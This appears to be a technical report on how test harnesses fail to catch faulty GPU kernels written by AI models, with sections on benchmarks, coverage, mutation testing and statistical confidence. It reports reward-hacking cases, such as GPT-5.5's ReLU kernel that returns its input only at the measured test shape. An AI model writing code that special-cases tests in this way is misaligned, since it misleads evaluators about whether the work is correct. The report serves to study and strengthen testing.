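The clearest case is ReLU. KernelBench draws the inputs for this task between 0 and 1, so there are no negative numbers for ReLU to set to zero. The model can see this because the prompt includes the code that generates the inputs. GPT-5.5's kernel returns the input unchanged if its shape is 4,096 by 393,216, as in the test, and runs a proper ReLU kernel for any other shape. The harness measured a 374-fold speed-up. On the negated inputs, the kernel's largest error was 1.0.

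The new values also exposed ordinary numerical mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculates a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. When these are nearly equal, the subtraction loses most of the significant digits. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the usual inputs, but 0.236 on inputs multiplied by 3 and 0.089 on inputs multiplied by 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues report that the hidden tests alone affected 29 of the 250 problems, or 11.6%. A problem counts as affected if at least one of seven models wrote a kernel for it that passed on the usual inputs and failed on a new set, so 11.6% is a share of problems, not of kernels. The count excludes six other problems where a second change, measuring speed against a faster PyTorch setting, also made a large difference. Of the 29, 26 involved a single operation.

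Some faulty kernels passed all four tests. Zhang and colleagues asked two language models to review the 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. On inspection, two of the six were legitimate specialisations, including the kernel with the loop limit of 64. Zhang and colleagues counted the other four as exploits.

One of the four, a kernel that computes running products along a row, is debatable. It stops when the product reaches 0 and leaves the remaining outputs at 0, which is correct for finite inputs because 0 times any finite number is 0. It is fast only because the usual inputs are below 1 and soon bring the product to 0, so it is closer to Gallego's mode D than to a wrong answer.

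For these four problems, Zhang and colleagues removed the input generator and the test sizes from the prompt and had the models write new kernels. None of the new kernels repeated the exploit. This is weak evidence that the prompt was responsible, since a model may also avoid the exploit on a second attempt with the original prompt. Removing the sizes also prevents the models from legitimately specialising a kernel for the input shape.

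### Varying shapes, values or both

Zhang and colleagues argue against varying the shape, because fixed loop limits and memory sizes are a normal way to make a kernel fast. They also point out that new shapes would never catch the ReLU kernel, which behaves correctly everywhere except at the measured shape. On the other side, Sarkar's softmax kernels with the wrong filler passed at regular row lengths whatever the values were. Each choice misses faults that the other catches:

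| Fault | New values, measured shape | New shapes, usual values | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU returns its input at the measured shape | Caught | Missed | Caught if the measured shape is included |
| Softmax has the wrong filler, measured on rows of 1,024 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Hinge loss uses the wrong target | Missed by the four scalings | Caught on small inputs | Caught |
| ReLU copies leftover entries unchanged | Missed | Missed | Caught |

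Another of the four exploits is the hinge-loss fault in a kernel by Kimi K2.6. The task's inputs are a square matrix of predictions and a list of targets, each +1 or −1. The loss for each entry is 1 minus the product of the prediction and the target for its column, or 0 if this is negative. The output is the average loss over the matrix. The kernel uses the target for the row instead, but with about a billion random predictions, its average is almost equal to the correct one.

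For a 2 by 2 matrix with both rows equal to 1, 0 and targets +1, −1, the correct losses are 0 and 1 in each row, averaging 0.5. The faulty kernel gets 0 and 1 in the top row but 2 and 1 in the bottom row, averaging 1. Repeating this pattern across the full-sized matrix gives the same two averages, so new values could also have caught the fault at the measured shape. Multiplying random numbers by a constant could not have caught it, because the numbers would still have no pattern.

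The last fault in the table is hypothetical, and detecting it requires varying shapes and values together. Suppose a ReLU kernel processes entries in groups of four and copies any leftover entries without setting the negative ones to 0. It is correct whenever the length is a multiple of four or all the values are positive. For five entries of −1, it returns four 0s and a −1. A harness that tests negative values only at length 4,096, and other lengths only with values between 0 and 1, will pass it every time.

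What a test should vary depends on the inputs the kernel is promised to handle. If it has to handle only one shape, the tester should fix the shape and vary the values, including some with a deliberate pattern. If it has to handle many shapes, each test should draw a new shape and new values. The measured shapes must stay among those that can be drawn, because a candidate can behave differently at exactly those shapes, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel did.

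### Kernels in real models

Running a kernel inside the model that will use it tests it on configurations and values that the kernel's own test may omit. In an earlier study appended to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues optimised kernels for 43 KernelBench tasks and then used them to train whole models. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster on its own but training was no faster, or the training test failed. This figure is a poor measure of specialisation, because a kernel that takes up a small part of the training time can be faster on every input without measurably speeding up training.

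*FastKernels* provides more direct evidence about correctness. Five AI agents each produced two sets of kernels, and the benchmark put each set into 11 real models, for 110 trials. Every kernel had already matched the production version's outputs on up to five recorded cases and had been at least as fast on average. The kernels ran correctly without changes in only 22 of the 110 trials (20%).

A set fails if any kernel in it fails, and the average set had about 14 kernels. If failures were independent and each kernel had an 89% chance of working, a set of that size would have about a 20% chance of working. Of the 245 kernel failures with an identified cause, 127 were crashes on shapes from the real model, 84 were incompatibilities with PyTorch's compiler, and 27 were kernels that ran but gave wrong outputs. Some sets passed every kernel test and still ruined the model's output, for instance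 by making an image generator produce only textures.

The correctness of some kernels also depended on which other kernels were in use. Of 71 winning kernels for whole layers, 26 became incorrect when the same agent's versions of the smaller operations inside them replaced the production versions. Each had passed its test with the production versions.

When a set of kernels failed, *FastKernels* removed the kernel responsible and ran the model again, until it found a subset that worked or used up its attempts. These runs were a held-out test of the original set but not of the surviving subset, because their results decided which kernels stayed in it.

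## Measuring how much a test suite covers

The kernels that failed inside real models had all passed a test suite first, and the number of tests passed doesn't show what the suite left out. Testers have three common ways to estimate these gaps before a failure in use. They can measure how much of the code the tests run, how many combinations of settings the tests try, or how many deliberately broken programs the tests reject.

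### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Fuzzers use it to choose inputs, and testers can use it to judge a finished suite. Testers should measure coverage on the candidate rather than the reference, because an optimised softmax may have separate code for each range of input sizes, while a PyTorch reference is a single call.

Comparison with the reference gives no evidence about a branch that no test executes. In Gallego's experiment, Gemini's kernel had a wrong constant in its code for a second prime, and none of the measured configurations used that prime. A coverage report would have listed the faulty lines as unexecuted, and the tester could have seen from the branch condition which input to add.

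A candidate can pass tests that never run its optimised code. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate for the image-recognition network MobileNetV1 that passed 24 tests. It defines a CUDA function but never calls it, so the tests were comparing PyTorch with itself. When called directly, the function returned an array of the wrong shape (32 × 224 × 224 instead of 10 × 32 × 112 × 112). Another candidate uses its own kernel only for arrays of up to 1,048,576 elements and leaves larger ones to PyTorch. The array in its KernelBench task has 1.9 billion elements, so PyTorch handles it.

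Full coverage is much weaker evidence than a gap in coverage. The softmax kernel with the wrong filler has no branch for leftover positions, because Triton's load instruction fills them in, so a single row of any length executes every line. If a programmer rewrote it with an explicit branch that either reads a value or supplies the filler, rows of 1,024 would leave the filler side unexecuted, which would be a useful warning. But the rows of 393,216 in KernelBench's softmax task would execute both sides, giving 100% branch coverage, and the faulty kernel would still pass because its errors are smaller than the tolerance.

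### Combination coverage

Combination coverage is the share of pairs, triples or larger groups of configuration values that the tests have tried together. Suppose a kernel has to handle rows of 3 or 1,024 entries, 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, and standard or transposed layout. That makes eight configurations. There are three ways to pick two of the settings and four ways to assign values to them, so there are 12 pairs. One test covers three pairs, and a harness that always uses the same configuration therefore covers 25% of them. Four tests can cover all 12:

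| Test | Row length | Data type | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 32-bit | Standard |
| 2 | 1,024 | 16-bit | Transposed |
| 3 | 3 | 32-bit | Transposed |
| 4 | 3 | 16-bit | Standard |

These tests cover only half of the eight triples. They would miss a fault that appears only for transposed 16-bit rows of 3.

Covering pairs of values saves more work as the number of settings grows. Ten settings with four values each give about a million configurations but only 720 pairs, which about 30 tests can cover.

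The range of the array's values can be another setting. The hypothetical ReLU kernel that copies leftover entries unchanged fails only on negative values in arrays of irregular length, and a table of the setting pairs tested would show if a harness had never tried the two together.

Any row of length 3 triggers the softmax fault, whatever the other settings. Pair coverage therefore helps only if the tester lists such a length. If the two lengths were 256 and 1,024, four tests would again score 100%, and the faulty kernel would pass all of them.

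### Mutation score

To calculate a mutation score, the tester makes many copies of a correct program, puts one small fault into each, and counts how many of these mutants the suite rejects. Unlike the other two measures, this one also tests the tolerance. The table shows four mutants of a correct 32-bit softmax kernel, compared with the reference at KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001:

| Fault inserted | Rows of 1,024, values 0 to 1 | Rows of 393,216, values 0 to 1 | Three 0s | Three 100s |
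|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler is 0 | Passes | Passes | Rejected | Passes |
| Maximum not subtracted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Rejected |
| Last output set to 0 | Rejected | Passes | Rejected | Rejected |
| Multiplies by the sum instead of dividing | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| **Mutation score** | 50% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

Each of the four mutants fails on at least one of the two short rows. Code that doesn't subtract the maximum fails on a row of 100s because *e*<sup>100</sup> is too large for the 32-bit format.

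Some mutants are not faulty. If a softmax kernel subtracts one more than the row's maximum, the change cancels out in the final division, so no test should reject it. Counting these mutants lowers every suite's score, and no general method can find them all.

Du and colleagues applied 124 rules for inserting faults to plain CUDA versions of 188 KernelBench tasks, which gave 10,303 mutants. They counted only the 7,384 mutants for which they had a valid input that exposed the fault. KernelBench's test, which uses five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, rejected 83.1% of those.

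The test missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, 22.9% of faults at array boundaries, 27.8% of faults in synchronising threads and 78.6% of precision faults. It often missed boundary faults because the benchmark's shapes fit the blocks exactly, so the code for leftover elements never ran. Most precision faults convert the result to fp16 before storing it, which normally changes a number by at most 0.05%. That is within a 1% tolerance, so exposing the fault probably requires an output too large for fp16.

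Mutation scores can also be used to measure how much each change to a test improves it. On a slightly larger set of mutants, the KernelBench-Verified test scored 8.5 percentage points higher than the original. Du and colleagues attribute 4.0 points to its scaled inputs and 4.5 to its tighter tolerance. They also used mutants to choose two inputs per task, which rejected 98.0% of mutants, and 94.8% of mutants that had not been used to choose them.

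### Whether mutants resemble the faults a search leaves behind

Mutation testing rests on an assumption that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out in 1978. They argued that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, so the faults that matter are mostly small mistakes. They also argued that tests which catch simple faults will usually catch complicated ones, and called this the coupling effect.

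Some faults in generated kernels do look like slips. Gemini's wrong constant and the softmax filler are each a mistake in a single value. To check their rules, Du and colleagues asked a model to write optimised kernels for 60 tasks, and three were wrong. One did not compile, and the other two had the kinds of fault that the rules cover. That is a very small sample, and no search had selected those kernels for their scores.

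GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which is wrong only at the measured shape, is a counterexample to the coupling effect. The corresponding simple mutant leaves out ReLU everywhere. A suite that tests positive values at the measured shape and negative values at a smaller one would reject the mutant, because the negative values come back unchanged, but would accept GPT-5.5's kernel.

A search makes this kind of mismatch more likely because it discards candidates whose faults the suite catches. The remaining faults are concentrated among those the suite misses, even if it misses few mutants. A mutation score is still useful for comparing two suites, and a surviving mutant points to a definite gap. Testers can make the score more relevant to a search by adding mutants that imitate what searches produce, such as kernels that are correct at only one shape or return a stored answer.

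### KernelMutate

Li and colleagues inserted faults into optimised kernels instead of plain ones. They took 90 CUDA kernels that an earlier project had accepted, choosing the fastest available for each task, and made 1,646 mutants from them. Before counting a mutant, they checked that the unmodified kernel agreed with the reference. This check failed for 22 of the 90 kernels, in eight cases because the outputs were wrong. Those 22 kernels account for 441 of the 571 mutants the team excluded.

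Testing on five random inputs, at a tolerance of 0.01, rejected 539 of the rest. Nine mutants were equivalent to the original as far as the harness could detect. The team then searched for inputs on which the survivors differed from the unmodified kernels. The first search used up to 32 runs per mutant and found such inputs for 68 mutants. A second search, with up to 103 more runs for each mutant that still showed no difference, found them for another 9. In 69 of these 77 cases, the input had deliberately structured values. The other 450 mutants remain unresolved.

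The five inputs caught 539 of 616 faults (87.5%) if all the unresolved mutants are harmless, but 539 of 1,066 (51%) if all of them are faulty. Du and colleagues get a single figure, 83.1%, only because they leave out unresolved mutants, and leaving them out may make a suite look better than it is.

Li and colleagues next tested 838 released kernels from CUDA-L1, Sakana AI's archive and a set of KernelBench samples. 548 of them passed on five random inputs, this time with a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. Of those, 498 (90.9%) failed at least one broader test. But 362 of the 498 failed only on 16-bit inputs, and 359 of those did not run on such inputs at all. The kernels' publishers had not clearly promised 16-bit support.

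The remaining 136 kernels, a quarter of those accepted, failed on 32-bit inputs. Even these failures vary in importance. Thirty kernels differed from the reference only in where NaN or infinity appeared. Another candidate computed ReLU correctly but, unlike the reference, overwrote its input array. This would replace negative values with zeros for any program that uses the array again, but the error could not show up on the task's inputs because they were all non-negative.

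Running 32 inputs of the usual kind instead of five raised the number of kernels rejected only from 177 to 179, out of 838. A broad suite with varied values and data types rejected 692. Another suite, which used the mutants and the candidate's source code to decide which tests to run, rejected the same 692 using 26.1% less GPU time. However, two simpler suites, one of boundary values and one that mainly varied the data type, together rejected the same 692 without using the mutants, so the experiment doesn't show that mutants help to choose tests.

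Harsher tests also flagged some correct kernels as faulty. All 11 methods tested on Sarkar's 26 kernels caught all ten faulty ones, so the results did not show which method was better at detecting faults. The broad suite also wrongly flagged seven of the 16 correct kernels, all on inputs close to overflow, while the guided suite wrongly flagged two.

### KernelAudit

In *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the same team audited existing kernels instead of inserting faults. They audited 716 kernels, including 60 built to break a rule, and compared the verdicts with those of six projects' acceptance tests, two of which were reconstructed from published descriptions. The audit checks the outputs, whether the candidate does the computation itself, and whether the timing covers all the work. It reached a verdict on 569 kernels, of which 397 failed.

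Of the kernels that each acceptance test had passed and the audit could decide, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit, mostly because they called a standard library for the main computation. On the two largest collections, the audit found wrong outputs in only 4.0% to 10.1% of the accepted kernels and forbidden library calls in 51.9% to 67.5%. The study introduced this ban itself, and the original prompts did not rule out library calls in general, so the overall failure rates are weak evidence of whether the kernels give the right answers.

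Two people reviewed a sample of 120 kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. Where both the audit and the reviewers reached a verdict, the audit caught an estimated 96% of the kernels the reviewers called defective but also failed 37% of those they called clean. The reviewers allowed library calls that were declared in the code. One kernel spent 99.6% of its GPU time in Nvidia's matrix multiplication library, and this part was labelled as unchanged in its comments. Both reviewers passed the kernel, but the audit failed it.

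The acceptance tests made errors in the other direction as well, rejecting between 5.2% and 12.2% of the 172 kernels that passed the audit.

The audit's output tests missed two of 12 kernels with planted faults. One returned an out-of-date stored answer, and the other was specialised to one shape. The audit had run each kernel on normally distributed values, 14 fresh random draws and a series of repeated calls, but it had no test designed to change the shape. A search is likely to produce faults like the two it missed, but ordinary mutation rules would not create them.

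### A verifier with twelve checks

Shah and Shrestha listed the properties a correct kernel should have and wrote a separate check for each. They ran the resulting verifier on kernels from KernelGYM, a system for training models to write Triton code.

| Property | Needs a tolerance | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs match on random, zero, very large and very small values | Yes | 608 |
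| Gradients match, as well as outputs | Yes | Not run |
| Outputs match at other shapes | Yes | 420 |
| Sums stay within a calculated rounding bound | Yes | 351 |
| Five runs give identical bytes | No | 126 |
| Sums are right on inputs that expose a bad order of addition | Yes | 136 |
| Outputs match in 32-bit, fp16 and bf16 | Yes | 287 |
| The kernel adds fp16 inputs in 32-bit precision | Yes | 352 |
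| NaN and infinity appear where the reference has them | No | 868 |
| Numbers below the format's normal range are treated as in the reference | No | 238 |
| The output is on the same device as the input | Compares no values | 45 |
| The compiled kernel fits the hardware's limits | Compares no values | Not run |

The check on repeated runs also looks for outputs that share memory, which Shah and Shrestha count separately. Only ten of the twelve checks applied, because the collection has no gradients or compilation records.

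The audit covered 2,638 kernels that the source system had accepted. "Accepted" here means that the collection lists a speed-up for the kernel, because it has no separate record of correctness. Shah and Shrestha found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels and describe 39.5% (1,043 kernels) as broken beyond any tolerance argument. The smaller group contains every kernel that mishandled NaN or infinity, gave different bytes on different runs, reused output memory, caused a CUDA error or failed to run. Mishandling numbers below the normal range doesn't place a kernel in this group, because many production kernels deliberately round such numbers to zero. Counting it would raise the share to 43.7%.

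### Whether every violation breaks a promise

The 39.5% depends mostly on the NaN check, without which it falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant to support NaN, but they still require the kernel to behave like the PyTorch module it replaces. That rule is reasonable for a library but harder to apply to a benchmark task that supplies only ordinary numbers.

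Some of the remaining 8.7% is also open to dispute, because requiring identical bytes allows no rounding differences between runs. A kernel that fails this requirement is indisputably wrong only if someone promised repeatable results. Reusing output memory is a clearer fault. One matrix multiplication kernel, with a recorded speed-up of 4.04 times, returned the same storage on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

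The wider figure depends less on the NaN check. Without that check, 42.9% of the kernels still have a violation, but some of these fail only at new shapes or in 16-bit formats, which their tasks may not have required.

Shah and Shrestha offer four answers to the charge that their verifier is simply too strict:

- Seven of their own kernels pass every check that applies. But they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances, and the test of other shapes applied to only one.
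- They inserted errors of known size into correct operations. The threshold for ordinary outputs was 147 times the rounding noise and a fifty-seventh of the smallest real error. This is good evidence for the numerical thresholds, though one other check had a margin of only 1.2.
- Their copy of KernelBench's test agreed with the original code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. This shows that they copied the usual test faithfully, but it has no bearing on whether the twelve checks ask too much.
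- They examined by hand 31 kernels that the usual test accepted and theirs rejected. They judged 16 broken outright, eight wrong only under a tight enough tolerance, and seven outside the scope of the audit.

They also point out that 1,487 kernels passed KernelBench's test and failed theirs, while only 14 did the reverse. This lopsided count doesn't show whether their test is better or just too strict, because either could produce it. They argue that a merely stricter test would disagree with KernelBench's in both directions, but a test that is stricter in every respect rejects everything the looser one rejects, so the two would disagree in only one direction.

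The hand examination of individual kernels is the most direct evidence, and it confirms that the usual test accepts some badly broken code. The team chose the 31 cases to represent every type of failure, so the proportions cannot be applied to all 1,487.

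## What a clean run proves about a program fixed in advance

Coverage and mutation scores point to gaps in a test suite, but they don't measure how likely a program that passed is to fail in use. Random testing can put an upper limit on that probability if the tester settles on the program before drawing the tests. A search breaks this condition by choosing among many candidates, so the simpler case of a single program comes first.

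### The limit after N clean tests

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of inputs drawn from the test distribution, the probability distribution that the harness uses. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A program with a failure rate above *p*<sub>max</sub> has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. A clean run therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most *p*<sub>max</sub>. The 3 in the approximation is the natural logarithm of 20.

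| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

KernelBench's paper uses five tests, which are very weak evidence by this measure. A program that fails on 40% of inputs still passes all five 8% of the time.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not how likely a particular program is to be good. If every program a tester received failed on half its inputs, about 3% would pass five tests, and the 45% limit would be wrong for all of those.

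The calculation also depends on conditions from an international safety standard, listed in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016). The tests must be independent, the tester must be able to detect every failure, and the inputs in use must follow the same distribution as the tests. Repeating KernelShift's tests adds nothing to *N* because their inputs never change. The limit also covers only errors larger than the tolerance.

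If a test fails and someone repairs the program, the count of clean tests restarts at zero. Engineers followed this rule for the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. About 4,600 clean tests are enough for that claim at 99% confidence.

Independence is the easiest of these conditions to relax. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) starts from a few beliefs about the failure rate and how strongly the tests are correlated. It then finds the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the program, so the claim is cautious even if the tests are correlated.

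### One failure in a billion

Some uses need far lower failure rates than a few thousand tests can support. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take three billion missions without a failure, which is three times as much testing.

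The numbers are so large partly because each mission involves many inputs. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so its failure rate per input has to be below about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether a program's debugging history could shorten the testing. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

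They allow an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in a test. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 16 days. GPU kernels can also be tested quickly. If running the kernel, running the reference and comparing the outputs takes 10 milliseconds, three billion tests take about a year on one GPU or three and a half days on a hundred.

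A tester with enough hardware can show that a kernel fails on at most one call in a billion for inputs like those in the test. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the kernel runs. Over ten billion calls, a failure rate of one in a billion would produce ten wrong results on average.

### When the inputs in use are different

The limit applies to the test distribution, and users may supply a different mix of inputs. Let *t*(*x*) be the probability that a test draws input *x*, and *d*(*x*) the probability that a user supplies it. If no input is more than *c* times as likely in use as in testing, then adding up the inputs *F* on which the program fails gives

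$$\sum_{x \in F} d(x) \;\le\; c \sum_{x \in F} t(x) \;=\; c\,p$$

The limit after *N* clean tests therefore rises from about 3/*N* to 3*c*/*N*.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests spread over five classes of input. If the classes are as common in use as in the tests, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. The class with the fewest tests had six, 0.2% of the total. If it makes up 10.2% of inputs in use, *c* is 51 and the limit rises to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 39% in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%.

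Adding just 300 tests of the rare class lowers the limit under the changed mix to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the limit at 0.1% even if any one class becomes ten percentage points more common.

Kernel shapes can make *c* very large. Suppose a harness draws row lengths evenly from 1 to 4,096, and a user's model always has rows of 1,024. That length is 4,096 times as likely in use as in testing, so 1,000 clean tests give a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. Getting the limit below 100% would take about 12,000 clean tests. A thousand clean tests at length 1,024 would give a limit of 0.3%.

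If users supply inputs that the tests can never draw, *c* is infinite. Passing any number of tests on rows of 1,024 puts no limit on the softmax kernel's failure rate on rows of three. If only some calls fall outside the test distribution, the tester can add their share of all calls to the limit on the overall failure rate. For example, if 2% of calls have untested shapes, that limit can't fall below 2%.

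*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting existing test results so that each class counts in proportion to its expected frequency in use. This gives a better estimate of the failure rate when some tests fail. When none fail, the estimated failure rate is zero whatever the weights, and the paper's margin of error would also be zero because it is proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate. A clean run needs the calculation with *c* instead.

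### A fault at exactly 0.5

What counts as one test depends on the fault. *Racer* reports a fault in the kernel library attorch that appears at only two input values. The function, hardshrink, replaces numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. PyTorch also replaces −0.5 and 0.5, while attorch's kernel keeps them. The kernel therefore returns 0.5 instead of 0 for an input of exactly 0.5, which fails under any sensible tolerance, but its output for 0.5000001 is correct.

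How often random data contain 0.5 depends on how the generator makes its numbers. A forum thread, *How does torch.rand() sample from uniform distribution?*, quotes code from an old version of PyTorch that takes a random 24-bit integer and divides it by 2<sup>24</sup>. The possible values are therefore 2<sup>−24</sup> apart, and 0.5 is one of 16,777,216. The chance that an array of a million such numbers contains it is

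$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-24}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 5.8\%$$

Five such arrays would expose the fault 26% of the time, and about 50 would expose it 95% of the time. An array the size of KernelBench's softmax input, with 1.6 billion elements, would contain 0.5 an average of 96 times, so one array would almost certainly expose the fault.

Lower precision also makes the fault easier to detect. When a harness rounds random numbers between 0 and 1 to bf16, about one in 340 becomes exactly 0.5, so a test on an array of a thousand elements would expose the fault 95% of the time.

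Hardshrink computes each output from a single input, so if the code treats every position alike, a million-element array with no mismatches counts as a million passed tests of single values. This puts an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the failure rate per element. The actual rate is 1 in 16.8 million, so a clean result is expected.

The same array is only one test of a shape. With *N* = 1 the limit is 95%, and even that requires the harness to have drawn the shape at random. Splitting the million elements among 1,000 small arrays of random shapes would still test a million values, and would also limit the failure rate across those shapes to 0.3%. (Large arrays would still need their own tests.)

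Each softmax output depends on its whole row, so running a softmax kernel on a matrix of 4,096 rows tests it on 4,096 sets of row values, all of the same length. The same matrix provides only one test of a kernel that averages the entire array into a single number.

### Predicting what remains from what has turned up

The 3/*N* limit uses only the fact that every test passed. Other estimates also use what the program did during those tests. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey. Each input is like an animal caught at random, and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path the program takes through its code, is like the animal's species. If many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably others that the tests have not yet triggered.

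The Good-Turing estimator makes this precise. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the Enigma cipher. Suppose *n* random inputs have produced *f*<sub>1</sub> species that appeared exactly once. Any of the *n* inputs could equally well have come last, and the last input would have been a discovery only if no other input shared its species. The chance that the next input discovers a new species is therefore about

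$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If each bug counts as its own species, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is at most the chance that it reveals a new species.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, no input had caused a crash, and 447 paths had each been taken by exactly one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million.

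These are loose limits on the risk of a crash, since most new paths are harmless. If AFL had drawn its inputs from a fixed distribution, the 3/*N* rule would have given a limit of 0.05 in a million after 12 hours, about 150 times lower. But Good-Turing measures how much of the program's behaviour is still unexplored, which helps a tester decide whether to continue.

Böhme also estimates how many species remain undiscovered. For large *n*, the estimate is *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>), where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of species that appeared exactly twice. After 12 hours, the estimate was another 1,427 paths, for a total of 6,371. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the earlier estimate was nearly 1,000 too high.

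For a kernel, the estimate depends on what counts as a species. Suppose the harness draws 1,000 row lengths evenly from 1 to 4,096 and each length is a species. On average, about 780 lengths appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next draw is a new length is 78%, which is also the true value. If each path through the code is a species instead, the faulty softmax kernel has only one, and the estimate falls to zero after two draws. Neither figure is the kernel's failure rate. The first overstates the risk if most lengths behave alike, and the second misses a fault on a path that has already been tested.

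Like the 3/*N* rule, these estimates depend on how the tester generates inputs. Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs that AFL could produce from its starting files. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer, and no more resources than the tester, finds something the tester missed.

A harness also records the size of each error. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of rare extremes to estimate the risk that more fuzzing will reveal a larger difference than any so far. This estimate could warn a tester whose largest errors are approaching the tolerance, but it could not predict the hardshrink fault, because the error is zero at every input that doesn't trigger it.

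### When earlier results choose the next inputs

AFL builds on inputs that reached new code, so its chance of finding a particular bug changes during the run. Suppose a program checks two bytes one after the other and fails only when both have particular values. A random input has a 1 in 65,536 chance of triggering the failure. Once AFL has saved an input with the right first byte, a random change to the second byte triggers the failure 1 time in 256, or 0.4%. If AFL saves that input after 10,000 clean inputs, the 3/*N* rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of failure, which is far too low for a next attempt that changes the second byte.

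Böhme's first study found that the estimators worked reasonably well with AFL despite this problem. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fixed distributions substantially underestimated the risk, so an engineer who relied on them might stop fuzzing orders of magnitude too early.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that the error can go in either direction. They count every piece of code as a species, so one input can reach many new species at once. In their illustration, the 100th input enters a new part of the program and raises the number of pieces seen once from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing divides 1,021 by 100 and gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece. There are three, which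 gives 0.03. On real programs with a fixed distribution, this cut the median error to a fifth of Good-Turing's. Good-Turing's estimates were too high, so a tester who used them would test for longer than necessary, not stop too early.

Lee and Böhme tested an existing estimator designed for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low on all of them. Their own version's estimates were typically about 30 times too high, which is safer but still very rough.

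A tester can avoid the problem by using adaptive inputs to look for counterexamples and a separate random sample to set the limit. If the program passes the fuzzer's tests unchanged and then passes 1,000 new draws from a fixed distribution, the 0.3% limit holds for that distribution, however the fuzzer chose its inputs.

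## What a clean run proves when the program was selected by its scores

A search weakens the evidence from a clean run in two ways. With enough candidates, a faulty one can pass by luck. If the search also reuses its tests, later candidates can fit those tests.

### Luck among many candidates

Suppose a search produces 10,000 faulty candidates that each fail on 1% of the test distribution, and the harness draws 300 fresh tests for each. Each candidate has a 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%, chance of passing all 300. That is low enough to give 95% confidence about a single program, but about 490 of the 10,000 will pass.

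The chance that at least one of *M* candidates passes is at most *M* times the chance for each. To keep it below 5% when each candidate has a failure rate *p*, the number of tests *N* must satisfy

$$M(1-p)^N \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(20M)}{p}$$

For 10,000 candidates and a failure rate of 1%, the logarithm is 12.2, so each candidate needs about 1,220 tests, only four times as many as a single program needs. A million candidates would need about 1,680 each. *M* has to count every candidate the harness tested, including those the search discarded.

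With too few tests, a longer search doesn't make the survivors more trustworthy. If the search also produces 100 correct candidates, 300 tests leave about 590 survivors, 83% of them faulty. Doubling the number of attempts doubles both the correct and the faulty survivors, so the percentage stays the same. Picking the fastest survivor can increase the chance of choosing a faulty one, since a kernel may be fast because it skips necessary work.

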